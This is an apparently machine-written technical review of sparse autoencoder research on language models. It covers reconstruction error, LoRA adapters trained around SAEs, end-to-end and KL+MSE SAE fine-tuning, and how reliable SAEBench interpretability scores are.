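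With the better baseline, Gurnee's result no longer supports a special kind of error, but this doesn't show that the errors are random. How much an error harms the predictions also doesn't determine whether the later layers can correct it. In the toy TopK SAE with three latents, $k = 1$ gives $(3, 0)$ for $(3, 1)$, and the second entry can't be recovered from that output. With $k = 2$, double-counting gave $(4.56, 2.08)$, which is further off but completely reversible. As long as the same two latents are active, subtracting 0.75 times the output's second entry from its first gives back 3, and a similar formula gives back 1.

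### How much of the error is predictable?

Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the original activation $x$ to the error vector $e$. Across SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, the map explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error. The squared length of the error was more predictable, with 70 to 95 percent of its variance explained.

A linear map could remove about half of the error, but this doesn't show that the error is easy to correct, because the map takes the original activation $x$ as its input and adapters after the SAE never receive it. An error can be fully predictable from $x$ even when the SAE's output has lost all the information needed to correct it. In the toy SAE with $k = 1$, for example, the error is always $(0, x_2)$ on tokens where the first latent is selected. This error is a linear function of $x$, but the output contains no trace of $x_2$.

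Engels and colleagues suspect that the linearly predictable part contains features that the SAE hasn't learned yet, because this part shrinks as SAEs get wider. The nonlinear part stays about the same size regardless of width, in the middle layers and at a fixed L0. They suggest that it contains fewer unlearned features, and the journal version, *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, proposes a new type of error, "introduced error", which the SAE itself adds. The double-counting in the toy example is one way an SAE could add error. Choosing the active latents with a slower, more accurate algorithm at the same L0 left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a poor choice of latents is probably not its main cause.

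Neither part alone causes most of the damage. When Engels and colleagues added each part back separately to the reconstruction in Gemma-2-9B, the loss recovered roughly in proportion to the size of that part, with perhaps slightly more recovery from the linear one. This doesn't rule out Karvonen's shared error, but it means that error isn't simply one of these two parts.

Engels and colleagues could predict a larger share of the error at low L0 and low width, and Chen and colleagues closed a larger share of the loss gap under the same conditions. This faintly links the two lines of work. Perhaps adapters help most when whole features are missing, because they can estimate those features from latents that tend to occur with them. *Feature Hedging* (2025) finds that correlated features distort narrow SAEs more than wide ones, which would have a similar effect.

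Some of the missing information affects the model's output. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a LessWrong post with preliminary results, studies how Gemma-2-2B predicts the verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". It measures performance with a score that is 1 for the full model and 0 when every node in the circuit is replaced with its average value. Replacing most of the residual-stream error vectors at the last token with their averages reduced a circuit's score to 0.13. Restoring about 25 latents around layers 18 and 19 to their original values raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85. The errors in earlier layers had apparently helped compute those latents.

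A commenter on the post proposed a more mundane explanation. Removing the errors may make activations so unlike normal ones that later layers fail, even if the errors contain no specific information. One of the post's contributors replied that substituting an error vector from a different prompt raised the score of the verb from that other prompt. This suggests that the errors contain information about the prompt, though both effects could occur.

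None of these studies measures how much of a given SAE's loss gap comes from lost information and how much from mismatch. One could estimate the split by training a much larger network to predict the original model's output from the latents' activations alone. The network's remaining KL divergence would be an upper limit on the lost information, and the difference between this limit and the adapted model's divergence would show how much the adapters could still improve.

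## Do the features keep their meaning in the fine-tuned model?

Fine-tuning a model around an SAE helps interpretability only if people can still interpret the latents afterwards. Chen and colleagues tested this on one SAE in Gemma-2-2B and found that an automated judge could describe the latents about as well as before, and some other scores rose. But none of these tests measures whether a latent's description from before fine-tuning still fits, and most don't measure the latent's effect on the model's output.

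### Triggers and effects

A latent has triggers, the texts that make it fire, and effects, the changes it makes to the model's output. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found a direction that fires on apostrophes and raises the model's score for "s". Most labels come from triggers alone. A person or a language model reads the texts that activate the latent most and summarises what they have in common.

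A latent's triggers depend on the encoder and the activation that reaches it, while its effects depend on its decoder direction and how every later layer responds to it. If the adapters all come after the SAE, each text activates the same latents as before, so a label that describes triggers stays just as accurate. Any score computed from latent activations must also stay the same, so an unchanged score isn't evidence that the adapters were harmless. The effects can still change. In Chen and colleagues' TopK runs, which also had adapters before the SAE, both triggers and effects could change.

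Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, shows that a latent's triggers are weak evidence of its effects. He shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE so that its latents wrote each other's directions. The automated interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can describe latents from their triggers, was 0.790 both before and after the shuffle.

A change in a latent's effect can correct an error in the SAE's reconstruction. In the earlier example, the SAE reconstructs a feature as 4 instead of 5, and an adapter multiplies its contribution by 1.25, which restores the effect the feature had in the original model. The useful comparison is therefore between a latent's effect in the adapted model and its effect in the original one.

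### Which effects can the adapters change?

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) estimate a latent's role from weights, without running the model on any text. They multiply the latent's encoder weights by the model's token embeddings to see which input tokens would activate it. They multiply its decoder direction $d_i$ by the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final vector into a score for each token, to see which output tokens the latent promotes.

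They also multiply $d_i$ by the query and key weights of the next layer's attention. More information flows from an earlier position to a later one when the later position's query has a large dot product with the earlier position's key. A latent can therefore redirect information between positions without directly promoting any token.

Chen and colleagues adapt the attention and MLP matrices but leave the embedding and unembedding alone. With adapters only after the SAE, a latent directly promotes the same tokens as before, apart from a rescaling when the model normalises the final vector. Its role in attention can change, because the next layer's query matrix goes from $W_Q$ to $W_Q + AB$. The latent's contribution to the query becomes

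$$(W_Q + AB)\,d_i = W_Q d_i + A(B d_i).$$

Suppose vectors have two entries, $W_Q$ leaves them unchanged, and the correction has $A = (0, 1)^\top$ and $B = (0.5, 0)$. For a latent with direction $(1, 0)$, the query contribution changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 0.5)$. Its dot product with the key $(0, 1)$ rises from 0 to 0.5, so the latent now draws information from positions with that key. A latent with direction $(0, 1)$ is unaffected, but one with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ gains $(0, 0.3)$, even if that change does not reduce the training loss. A low-rank adapter can't adjust thousands of overlapping latents one at a time, so a correction meant for one also changes others.

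Much of a middle-layer latent's effect probably passes through weights that the adapters change. Liu and Deng counted the latents that directly promote a coherent group of tokens, such as different spellings of one word. In Gemma-2-2B, an average of 24 percent of the latents in each layer qualified, with more in the early and late layers and fewer in the middle. The percentage depends on the cut-offs they chose, but the pattern across layers held when they changed the cut-offs. Latents in the middle layers aligned most strongly with the next layer's queries and keys. Chen and colleagues' SAE sits after layer 12 of 26, and in their Gemma Scope runs, adapting the next layer alone gave most of the benefit.

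Liu and Deng checked their estimates by setting latents to zero in unadapted models. Removing a latent that their method linked to a token typically changed that token's score by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, while removing a comparable latent at the same position changed it by 0.02 to 0.13. Removing a latent that their method linked to queries affected the next layer's attention at least 43 times as much as removing a comparable latent, taking the median in each set of tests. They did not study adapted models, but repeating their calculation with the adapted weights would be a way to find the latents whose roles had changed most, using little compute.

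### What reaches the SAE when earlier layers change?

Adapters in earlier layers change the activations the SAE receives, so they differ from its training data. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) measured such changes in Gemma-2-9B after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on instructions, with no SAE inserted. The similarity between the original and adapted activations was at least 0.998 at layer 5 and 0.935 to 0.950 at layer 38, on a measure that equals 1 when two sets of activations match up to rotation and scale. If adapters trained around an SAE behave similarly, an SAE late in the network would receive a more altered input than an early one.

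Prasanth K also argues that LoRA creates features that the original model's SAEs can't capture, but the evidence for this is weak. When he passed only the change in activation through a Gemma Scope SAE, the error was larger than the change itself. But the SAE had learned to reconstruct whole activations, so there is no reason to expect it to reconstruct the difference between two of them.

He then trained new SAEs on the changes and compared their decoder directions with Gemma Scope's. The average best match had a cosine similarity of 0.071, which he contrasts with a value near zero for random directions. Zero is the right baseline for one random pair, but the best match among 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.067. By this measure, the new directions looked random relative to the old ones. LoRA's changes may have little to do with the old latents,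 or training may have barely moved many of the new directions from their random starting points. The adapted model also gave the same outputs as the original on his test prompts. Chen and colleagues' adapters had to work through an SAE, so their changes may look quite different.

### The SAEBench tests

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes eight measures of an SAE's quality, among them the usual reconstruction measures. Chen and colleagues used five of its tests that go beyond reconstruction.

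*Sparse probing* measures how well single latents match concepts that people have labelled, such as a text's language or its subject's profession. It picks the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, trains a simple classifier on that latent alone, and measures the classifier's accuracy. It then repeats this with more latents.

*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) builds on the professor-and-nurse experiment by Marks and colleagues, where a classifier had learned to rely on gender. The test sets the latents most closely associated with gender to zero and computes

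$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy with those latents set to zero, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias. In the original experiment, these were 61.9, 88.5 and 93.0 percent, which would give a score of $26.6 / 31.1 = 0.86$. But the latents in that experiment were chosen by hand, while SAEBench picks a fixed number automatically.

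*Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) extends this to several classes at once. It zeroes the latents that matter most to one class's classifier and compares that classifier's drop in accuracy with the average drop for the other classifiers. If accuracy falls by 20 points for nurses and by an average of 3 points for other professions, the score is 0.17. A high score means the classes depend on different latents.

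For *automated interpretability*, a language model writes a description of a latent from texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict which of 14 other texts activate it. Usually only about four do, so answering "none" every time would score about 0.71. *Absorption* measures the extent to which a latent for a general property, such as "starts with S", fails to fire because more specific latents fire instead.

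All five tests need only the SAE and the activations that reach it, so they don't run the later layers. An earlier version of the absorption test measured effects on the model's output, but Karvonen and colleagues dropped that step because it fails late in the network. SCR and TPP use the decoder, but they measure its effect on a small classifier rather than on the language model's predictions. Adapters placed after an SAE therefore can't change any of these scores, and Chen and colleagues' results reflect only the adapters in layers 1 to 12.

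SAEBench also includes RAVEL, which does run the rest of the model. It replaces some of the latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", then checks whether the model places Paris in Japan while still giving its language as French. Chanin's shuffled decoder cut the RAVEL score from 0.697 to 0.290, so RAVEL can detect changes in the latents' effects that automated interpretability misses. Chen and colleagues did not use RAVEL because SAEBench did not yet include it when they ran their tests.

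### Did the scores improve?

Chen and colleagues report that SCR rose from 0.448 to 0.526 and TPP from 0.372 to 0.412, when taking the best result over different numbers of removed latents. Probing with one latent improved from 0.732 to 0.760. Automated interpretability fell from 0.832 to 0.830, and absorption, where lower is better, rose from 0.205 to 0.210.

Chen and colleagues report no repeated seeds or error ranges for these scores, but Chanin supplies a rough substitute. He ran each test except absorption five times on fixed SAEs, changing only the random seed. He calculated that two single scores must differ by about 3.93 times the standard deviation across seeds for the difference to be reliable at the 95 percent level. The last column below applies this threshold to his results for a Gemma Scope SAE at the same layer of the same model. That SAE has about 16,000 latents, while Chen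 and colleagues' has 18,432.

| Test | Original model | Adapted model | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.253 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 50 latents | 0.448 | 0.447 | 0.086 |
| SCR, 100 latents | 0.400 | 0.526 | 0.083 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.325 | 0.342 | 0.145 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.059 |
| TPP, 100 latents | 0.194 | 0.266 | 0.094 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.372 | 0.412 | 0.024 |
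| Probing with 1 latent | 0.732 | 0.760 | 0.016 |
| Probing with 2 latents | 0.832 | 0.833 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.832 | 0.830 | 0.012 |
| Absorption | 0.205 | 0.210 | unknown |

Nearly three quarters of the gain in average SCR comes from one of the seven settings Chen and colleagues tried, removing 100 latents. With 50 latents removed, where the original model scores highest, the two models tie. The gain of 0.126 at 100 latents exceeds the difference needed, but one large gap among seven settings is weaker evidence than the same gap at a setting chosen in advance.

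A gain in SCR with 100 latents removed is also poor evidence of better latents. Chanin trained SAEs on artificial data with known true features, so he could check each test against how well an SAE had recovered them. SAEs that had recovered the features better tended to score lower on SCR when 50 or more latents were removed, though the correlation was weak at 100.

TPP rose at all seven settings, but these are versions of one test, not independent results. The gain is clearest with 500 latents removed, a setting where Chanin found that an SAE's TPP score falls as training continues. He advises researchers not to use SCR or TPP. With 10 latents removed, which he treats as the standard setting, neither the SCR gain nor the TPP gain exceeds the noise.

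The improvement in one-latent probing is more credible, because probing tracked the true features reasonably well in Chanin's artificial data. But whether the improvement of 0.028 exceeds the noise depends on which SAE is used to estimate the noise. Based on his results for an SAE with about 65,000 latents, the difference would need to be 0.035. The gain also disappears when the probe uses two latents, perhaps because the adapters shifted some information from a concept's second-best latent to its best one. All these noise estimates cover only the variation from rerunning a test. Retraining the adapters could change the scores further, and Chen and colleagues don't report doing so.

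The automated interpretability score stayed steady, so the adapters plainly didn't make many latents respond to a mix of unrelated triggers. But the score doesn't measure whether latents kept their meaning, because the judge writes a new description for each latent in the adapted model. If a latent switched from apostrophes to Chinese text, the judge could describe it just as well and the score would not fall. The other tests also select their latents afresh. One could test whether the old labels still apply by using the old descriptions to predict activations in the adapted model. Chen and colleagues don't report this test, or how often the same latents fire on the same text in the two models.

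### Steering with four latents

Chen and colleagues saw that SAEBench, as they used it, said nothing about next-token predictions, so they added a steering test. Steering means changing an activation on purpose to encourage or suppress some behaviour. For a latent with direction $v$ of length 1, they replaced the activation $x$ with

$$x + \alpha\,(x \cdot v)\,v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 1$, this doubles the component of $x$ along $v$.

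They picked four latents, one each for machine learning, San Francisco, Donald Trump and Covid-19. For each latent they used 500 positive texts, which GPT-4o-mini wrote to match the latent's description and examples, and 500 negative texts, split equally among Arabic tweets, medical facts, recipes, Shakespeare quotations and legal writing. Good steering should make the positive texts more likely without changing the likelihood of the negative ones.

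They tuned $\alpha$ separately for the original and the adapted model to raise the likelihood of the positive texts while raising that of the medical facts as little as possible. They used the other negative texts for testing. They rescaled the log-likelihoods so that the values before steering ran from 0 to 100. The table shows the increase in likelihood from steering in the adapted model minus the increase in the original, with 90 percent confidence intervals.

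| Latent | Positive texts | Negative texts |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 2.50 ± 0.56 | 0.20 ± 0.40 |
| San Francisco | 0.97 ± 0.76 | 0.06 ± 0.20 |
| Machine learning | 0.86 ± 0.82 | −0.84 ± 0.43 |
| Covid-19 | 0.44 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.06 |

Steering worked better on the positive texts for all four latents, although a 95 percent interval for the machine learning latent would include zero. On the negative texts, steering improved for the machine learning latent, and the other three differences are indistinguishable from zero. The gains are small on a scale of 100. The example that Chen and colleagues plot in the main text, Donald Trump, is their best result.

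Each interval measures variation between texts for one latent, so the intervals give no evidence about the other 18,000 or so latents. If adaptation were equally likely to help or hurt steering with a latent, all four would improve by chance one time in sixteen. Chen and colleagues also chose latents with clear topics, so the result may not extend to latents for grammar or punctuation, or to latents that nobody can describe.

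The test comes closer than SAEBench to checking whether labels still describe effects, because the labels determined the positive texts and the measure was the model's own predictions. It would still miss many changes. For instance, it couldn't detect whether the Donald Trump latent had begun to promote other politicians, because all the negative texts are far from the four topics. The formula also changes the component along $v$ whether or not the latent is active, so the result is about a direction in the residual stream and only indirectly about the latent. In the toy TopK SAE with $k = 1$, the third latent is off for $x = (3, 1)$, yet steering along its direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ with $\alpha = 1$ moves $x$ to $(4.56, 3.08)$.

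### How a label could stop fitting

When adapters use a latent as a cue for a correlated feature that the SAE misses, the latent takes on that feature's effects as well as its own. Suppose an SAE has a latent for recipes but none for instructions such as "stir" or "chop", and the original model represents both. Most recipes contain instructions, so the adapters may learn to use the recipe latent as a cue for instructions too. The latent still activates on the same text, and "recipes" still describes that text accurately. But removing the latent now also removes the effect of instructions, and a researcher who found it in a circuit would attribute to recipes effects that came from instructions in the original model.

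Adapters on both sides of the SAE could also hide information in how strongly a latent fires. In the toy TopK SAE with $k = 1$, the activations $(3, 0)$ and $(3, 1)$ both come out as $(3, 0)$, so the second feature is lost. An adapter in an earlier layer could add ten times the second entry to the first. The SAE would then receive $(3, 0)$ or $(13, 1)$ and return $(3, 0)$ or $(13, 0)$, and a later layer could treat any value above 8 as a sign that the second feature was present. The first latent would now carry two features, but automated interpretability would not detect the change because the latent would fire on the same tokens as before.

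It is unclear how much of this happens in practice. The adapters have low rank and train briefly, and the activations after the SAE move slightly closer to the original model's. Both facts make an elaborate code less likely. Borrowing the effects of a correlated feature is easier to learn than such a code.

Chen and colleagues tested for neither problem. They did not have people judge the latents, check whether old labels predict effects in the adapted model, or compare circuits between the two models. To test for borrowed effects, one could subtract a latent's contribution from the residual stream in both models, on the same text, and compare how the predictions change. If removing the recipe latent affected instructions only in the adapted model, its old label would no longer fully describe what it does. To test for hidden codes, one could train a small classifier to predict unrelated features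 from a latent's strength and see whether it does better on the adapted model than on the original.

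## What changes when the autoencoder is adjusted instead?

Adjusting the SAE leaves the language model unchanged and closes about as much of the loss gap as adapting the model does. One way is to train the SAE on the model's output from the start. Another, which takes less compute, is to train it on squared error as usual and bring in the model's output only at the end. The two work about equally well except for very sparse codes. Both methods change the latents, and tests of the latents' quality give mixed results.

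### Training an SAE on the model's output

Squared reconstruction error counts every part of an activation, whether or not the later layers use it, so an SAE can spend latents on details that make no difference to the predictions. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, proposed end-to-end SAEs to prevent this. They insert the SAE into a frozen language model and train it to keep the predictions close to the original ones:

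$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL} + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The KL term compares the same two predictions as in LoRA adaptation, but the gradient updates the SAE instead of the model. The loss does not require the SAE to reconstruct $x_\ell$, so the SAE can output any vector that leads to the right prediction.

Suppose the layer after the SAE adds the first entry of the residual stream to the second, and the prediction depends only on the second. The original activation $(2, 0)$ becomes $(2, 2)$. If the SAE outputs $(0, 2)$ instead, the next layer leaves it unchanged and the prediction is the same, so the KL divergence is zero. But the SAE has already put the 2 in the second entry, which the next layer does in the original model. A researcher who traced a circuit through this SAE would wrongly conclude that the original model had the answer in the second entry before that layer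 ran.

To discourage such shortcuts, Braun and colleagues also trained SAEs with a penalty on errors in the later layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \text{KL} + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-\ell}\sum_{i>\ell} \lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i \rVert_2^2,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. In the example, the activation one layer later is $(0, 2)$ instead of $(2, 2)$, a squared error of 4, so the shortcut now has a cost. The sum leaves out the SAE's own layer, which lets the SAE get $x_\ell$ wrong where the next layers put it right. But the residual stream carries everything forward, so dropping a component that no layer reads still counts as an error at every later layer. Braun and colleagues accept that the term may push the SAE to learn some unimportant features.

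Their main experiments used GPT-2 small, an early model with 12 layers. Each SAE used ReLU, had 46,080 latents and was trained on about 410 million tokens. The table compares three SAEs with similar loss gaps, all from the middle of the model. A latent is live if it fires at least once in 500,000 tokens.

| | Standard SAE | KL only | KL and later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 69.4 | 27.5 | 36.8 |
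| Live latents | 26,000 | 22,000 | 15,000 |
| Loss gap (nats) | 0.145 | 0.144 | 0.125 |
| Length of output relative to input | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Training time | 4 h 45 min | 11 h 20 min | 11 h 24 min |

The KL-only SAE uses 60 percent fewer latents per token than the standard SAE at the same loss gap. The SAE with the downstream term uses 47 percent fewer and has a smaller gap. At any number of latents per token between 50 and 300, both have less than 45 percent of the standard SAE's loss gap. Extra compute doesn't explain this, because doubling the training data or adding two thirds more latents to the dictionary hardly improved the standard SAE.

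The reduction in live latents is less certain. Braun and colleagues found that a higher learning rate reduces the number of live latents in every kind of SAE, and that runs with larger gradients tended to have fewer live latents. Gradients in the run with the downstream term were about 27 times as large as those in the standard run, so some of the reduction may come from training dynamics rather than the objective.

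The standard SAEs also used the L1 penalty, which causes shrinkage, so they were a fairly weak baseline. When Karvonen later compared TopK SAEs in Gemma-2-2B at $k = 160$, training on squared error alone did as well as end-to-end training or slightly better.

The KL-only SAE achieved a sparse code, but its activations at every later layer were much further from the original model's than the standard SAE's were. Adding the downstream term reduced these errors to almost the standard level. KL-only SAEs trained with different random seeds also learned quite different sets of latents, whereas the other two kinds learned similar sets across seeds. Many sets of latents can evidently produce the right output, so matching the output doesn't identify the features that the model uses.

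The KL-only SAE's output was also less than a third as long as the original activation. The L1 penalty pushes latent activations to be small, and the KL term only weakly counteracts this because GPT-2's layers normalise the residual stream before processing it. But later layers still add their outputs to the shortened vector, and if those outputs are their usual size, they are about three times too large relative to the SAE's output.

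Some of what an end-to-end SAE leaves out seems unimportant. Before layer 10, the direction along which GPT-2's activations vary most has almost no effect on predictions after the first token. Replacing the activations' component along this direction with one from another text changed the output by only 0.01 nats of KL divergence. In one cluster of latents that point away from this direction, 593 belonged to the standard SAE and 2 to the SAE with the downstream term. Braun and colleagues weighted that term at only 0.05 at this layer, versus 2.5 at the two earlier layers they studied, which reduced the pressure on the SAE to reconstruct the direction.

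They also had a language model describe about 200 latents from each SAE and scored the descriptions. At a similar L0, latents from standard SAEs and from SAEs with the downstream term scored equally well. At a similar loss gap, those from SAEs with the downstream term scored higher at two of the three layers.

### KL+MSE fine-tuning

End-to-end training is slow because every step runs the language model with and without the SAE and sends gradients back through the model. Karvonen found that a short end-to-end stage at the end of training is usually enough. He trained SAEs on squared error for 475 million tokens, then on squared error and KL divergence together for the last 25 million. The final stage closed 20 to 50 percent of the loss gap.

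His squared error compares the reconstruction with the activation at the SAE's own layer, not at later ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \text{KL}\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\text{KL} + 10^{-8}}.$$

The squared error and the KL divergence differed in size by a factor of 50 to 1,000, depending on the model, the layer and whether he normalised the activations. He multiplies the KL divergence by a factor $\alpha$, recomputed for every batch, that makes the two terms equal. If the squared error is 200 and the KL divergence is 0.4 nats, $\alpha$ is 500 and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(200 + 200) = 200$.

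The value of this loss is always practically the same as the squared error alone, so the KL term may seem to do nothing. It works because $\alpha$ counts as a constant when one computes gradients, as McDougall and colleagues specify for their version. Write $M$ for the squared error and $K$ for the KL divergence. The gradient is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\nabla M + \frac{M}{K}\nabla K\Big) = \frac{M}{2}\big(\nabla \ln M + \nabla \ln K\big).$$

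Lowering the KL divergence by 1 percent counts as much as lowering the squared error by 1 percent, however large either one is. Braun and colleagues had to tune the balance between the two by hand.

Keeping the total on the scale of the original squared error should also keep a ReLU SAE's sparsity penalty at roughly the right strength. L0 still drifted somewhat, and Karvonen corrected it by changing the penalty by 0.1 percent at each step.

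He compared this short fine-tune with training on the combined loss throughout, using SAEs with about 65,000 latents in Gemma-2-2B. At $k = 40$, 80 and 160, the short fine-tune matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time. At $k = 20$ it did worse and had not converged, so very sparse codes may need more tokens or a different learning rate. Adapters closed the largest share of the gap at low L0, so they might have an advantage on very sparse codes, but there is no known comparison of the two methods there.

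The saving can be much larger than half. Someone training six SAEs on squared error at a middle layer can collect one set of activations for all six and stop the model at that layer. Karvonen estimates that end-to-end training would need up to 48 times as much compute for the activations. He multiplies 4 (for two forward passes and a backward pass) by 2 (for running the whole model) and by 6 (for not sharing activations between SAEs). That estimate is too high, because the layers before the SAE need to run only once per step and the gradient passes only through the layers after it. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, as he assumes, the factor is 30.

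### What happens to the latents?

Fine-tuning the SAE changes the latents directly, so their quality has to be measured again. Karvonen took SAEs from SAEBench's baseline suite, fine-tuned them with a KL+MSE loss for 15 million tokens and repeated the benchmark's tests.

| Type of SAE | Scores that rose | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Sparse probing, RAVEL | SCR, TPP |
| TopK | SCR, TPP | RAVEL, unlearning |

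Unlearning measures how well the model can be made to forget a subject by suppressing latents. The ReLU SAEs changed substantially. The TopK SAEs changed less, and not consistently, although their gains in SCR and TPP were clearer when the best number of latents to remove was chosen instead of being fixed at 20.

Chanin's findings give more reason to trust probing and RAVEL than SCR and TPP. On that basis, fine-tuning helped the ReLU SAEs and may have slightly harmed the TopK ones. Karvonen suggests that ReLU SAEs had more room to improve, because they reconstruct activations less accurately and suffer from shrinkage.

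Fully end-to-end SAEs did notably worse than SAEs trained on squared error on RAVEL, absorption, SCR and TPP, even though their cross-entropy was similar to that of the fine-tuned SAEs. Karvonen suspects that the order of the training data is the cause. End-to-end training has to process whole texts, so the activations in a batch are similar, whereas standard training usually shuffles activations from many texts. But his squared-error SAEs trained on the same unshuffled data, so the order alone can't explain the difference. The scores also hardly changed when he fine-tuned TopK SAEs with 32 texts per batch instead of 2. It seems more likely that prolonged training on the output leads to different latents, as the results for KL-only SAEs in GPT-2 also suggest.

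Karvonen also measured how much fine-tuning changed the SAE weights, using the cosine similarity between the weights before and after. The decoder changed more than the encoder in the TopK SAEs of both widths and in the ReLU SAE with about 65,000 latents, but the encoder changed more in the ReLU SAE with about 16,000. He infers that width affects how the weights adapt, but doesn't explain why it would do so only for ReLU.

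In most of these SAEs, then, fine-tuning changed what latents add to the reconstruction more than what activates them, so many old labels may still be accurate after a short fine-tune. Karvonen didn't test this, and even small encoder changes can affect which latents fire in a TopK SAE, since a latent may stop firing when another latent's score rises above its own.

### Is it better to adapt the model or the SAE?

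Chen and colleagues compared the training time of their adapters with that of end-to-end SAEs. They trained a TopK SAE on squared error, pausing after each tenth of the run to fit rank-64 adapters to the current SAE. They trained the end-to-end SAEs with the same $k = 64$, but on KL divergence alone. The table shows how many hours each approach took to reach a given loss, including the time spent training the SAE.

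| Model | Loss reached | SAE and adapters | End-to-end SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.60 | 12 | 37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.57 | 12 | 243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.73 | 9 | 96 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.70 | 70 | 156 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.67 | not reached | 213 |

The adapters were between 2 and 20 times faster. On Gemma-2-2B, the time is 12 hours for both losses because adapting the SAE after a tenth of its training already lowered the loss to 2.57. Most of those 12 hours went into training the SAE. The best adapted version took 107 hours, and if that was the fully trained SAE, fitting the adapters took only one or two hours each time. Anyone who starts from a public SAE would need little more than the time to fit the adapters.

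On Llama-3.2-1B, the end-to-end SAE ended with a lower loss than the adapters, with a gap of about 0.12 nats compared with 0.15. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their end-to-end SAEs may not have converged after more than a week of training, and that they didn't tune the learning rate. They took it from Gao and colleagues, who had chosen it for a different objective. A well-tuned end-to-end SAE might have trained faster and ended with a lower loss than the adapters on Gemma-2-2B too.

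They suggest that their method is faster because modifying the whole model gives training more degrees of freedom. But on Gemma-2-2B, rank-64 adapters in every layer have about 83 million parameters, slightly fewer than the roughly 85 million in the SAE, which has 18,432 latents. A simpler explanation is that the adapters start from an SAE that already reconstructs activations well, while the end-to-end SAE starts from random weights. KL+MSE fine-tuning also starts from a trained SAE, and Karvonen reports that it takes slightly less time than training adapters. The adapters are therefore 2 to 20 times faster than end-to-end training from scratch, but not faster than adjusting an existing SAE.

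When Karvonen compared the two kinds of fine-tuning, adjusting the SAE performed slightly better than adapters placed in every layer and clearly better than adapters placed only after the SAE. Both methods used 25 million tokens, more than Chen and colleagues used on the same model, so the token budget did not put the adapters at a disadvantage.

The comparison was less fair on rank, since he used 16 and Chen and colleagues used 64 for their TopK SAEs. In the Gemma Scope runs, raising the rank from 1 to 256 gained at most 25 percentage points. Going from 16 to 64 is one of the four fourfold increases in that range, so it might gain about 6 points. That could cancel the slight lead over adapters in every layer, but probably not the large lead over adapters placed only after the SAE.

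The learning rate may have put the adapters at a further disadvantage, since LoRA often works best with a higher learning rate than ordinary fine-tuning and both methods used $5 \times 10^{-5}$. The two approaches are therefore close to a tie on loss for a TopK SAE. Adjusting the SAE looks better for a JumpReLU SAE, because adapters can only be placed after it, but this still needs to be checked on an actual JumpReLU SAE.

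Besides their effect on the loss, the two methods differ in which weights they change. A fine-tuned SAE can run beside the original model, while adapters modify the model and leave the SAE's weights unchanged. Only adapters have reported results with several SAEs inserted at once, since neither Braun and colleagues nor Karvonen reports the loss with more than one SAE in the model. In principle, one could fine-tune several SAEs together on the same loss, which would be a useful experiment for circuit analysis.

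### Training the model and the SAE together

A third option is to change both. *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models* (Lai and Heimersheim, 2024), a LessWrong post, trains a language model from scratch with SAEs before and after every block. The model's loss includes the SAEs' losses as a regularisation term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{1}{L}\sum_i \lambda_i \left(\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec},i}}{\lVert X_i \rVert} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse},i}\right).$$

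$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy, and the other two terms are the reconstruction and sparsity losses of SAE $i$. The model learns to predict text while keeping its activations easy to encode sparsely. It could also lower the reconstruction loss just by shrinking its activations. For example, halving every activation would cut the squared error to a quarter. Lai and Heimersheim therefore divide the reconstruction loss by $\lVert X_i \rVert$, the size of the activations.

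After training the model, the researchers discarded its SAEs and trained new ones on its activations. A commenter asked whether the original SAEs might seem better than they were because they were trained alongside the model. The reply was that the originals were quite good, but that only new SAEs could show that the model's weights had changed. If the new SAEs also do better, the model has become easier to encode in general, rather than only adjusting to one particular SAE.

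The new SAEs had smaller loss gaps than SAEs trained on unregularised models, averaged over ten pairs of models, though the benefit was unreliable at one of the four layers. The loss gap was also smaller when SAEs were used at every layer at once. The regularised models predicted text slightly better too, perhaps because the extra term reduced overfitting.

These models were tiny, with 4 layers, a 64-dimensional residual stream and about 200,000 parameters, and they learned to predict single characters of Shakespeare. Lai and Heimersheim don't expect the method to become popular, because it requires retraining the language model with the SAEs attached. They also point out that a model could lower both L0 and the loss gap by packing several features into each latent, which would reduce interpretability, though they saw no sign of this.

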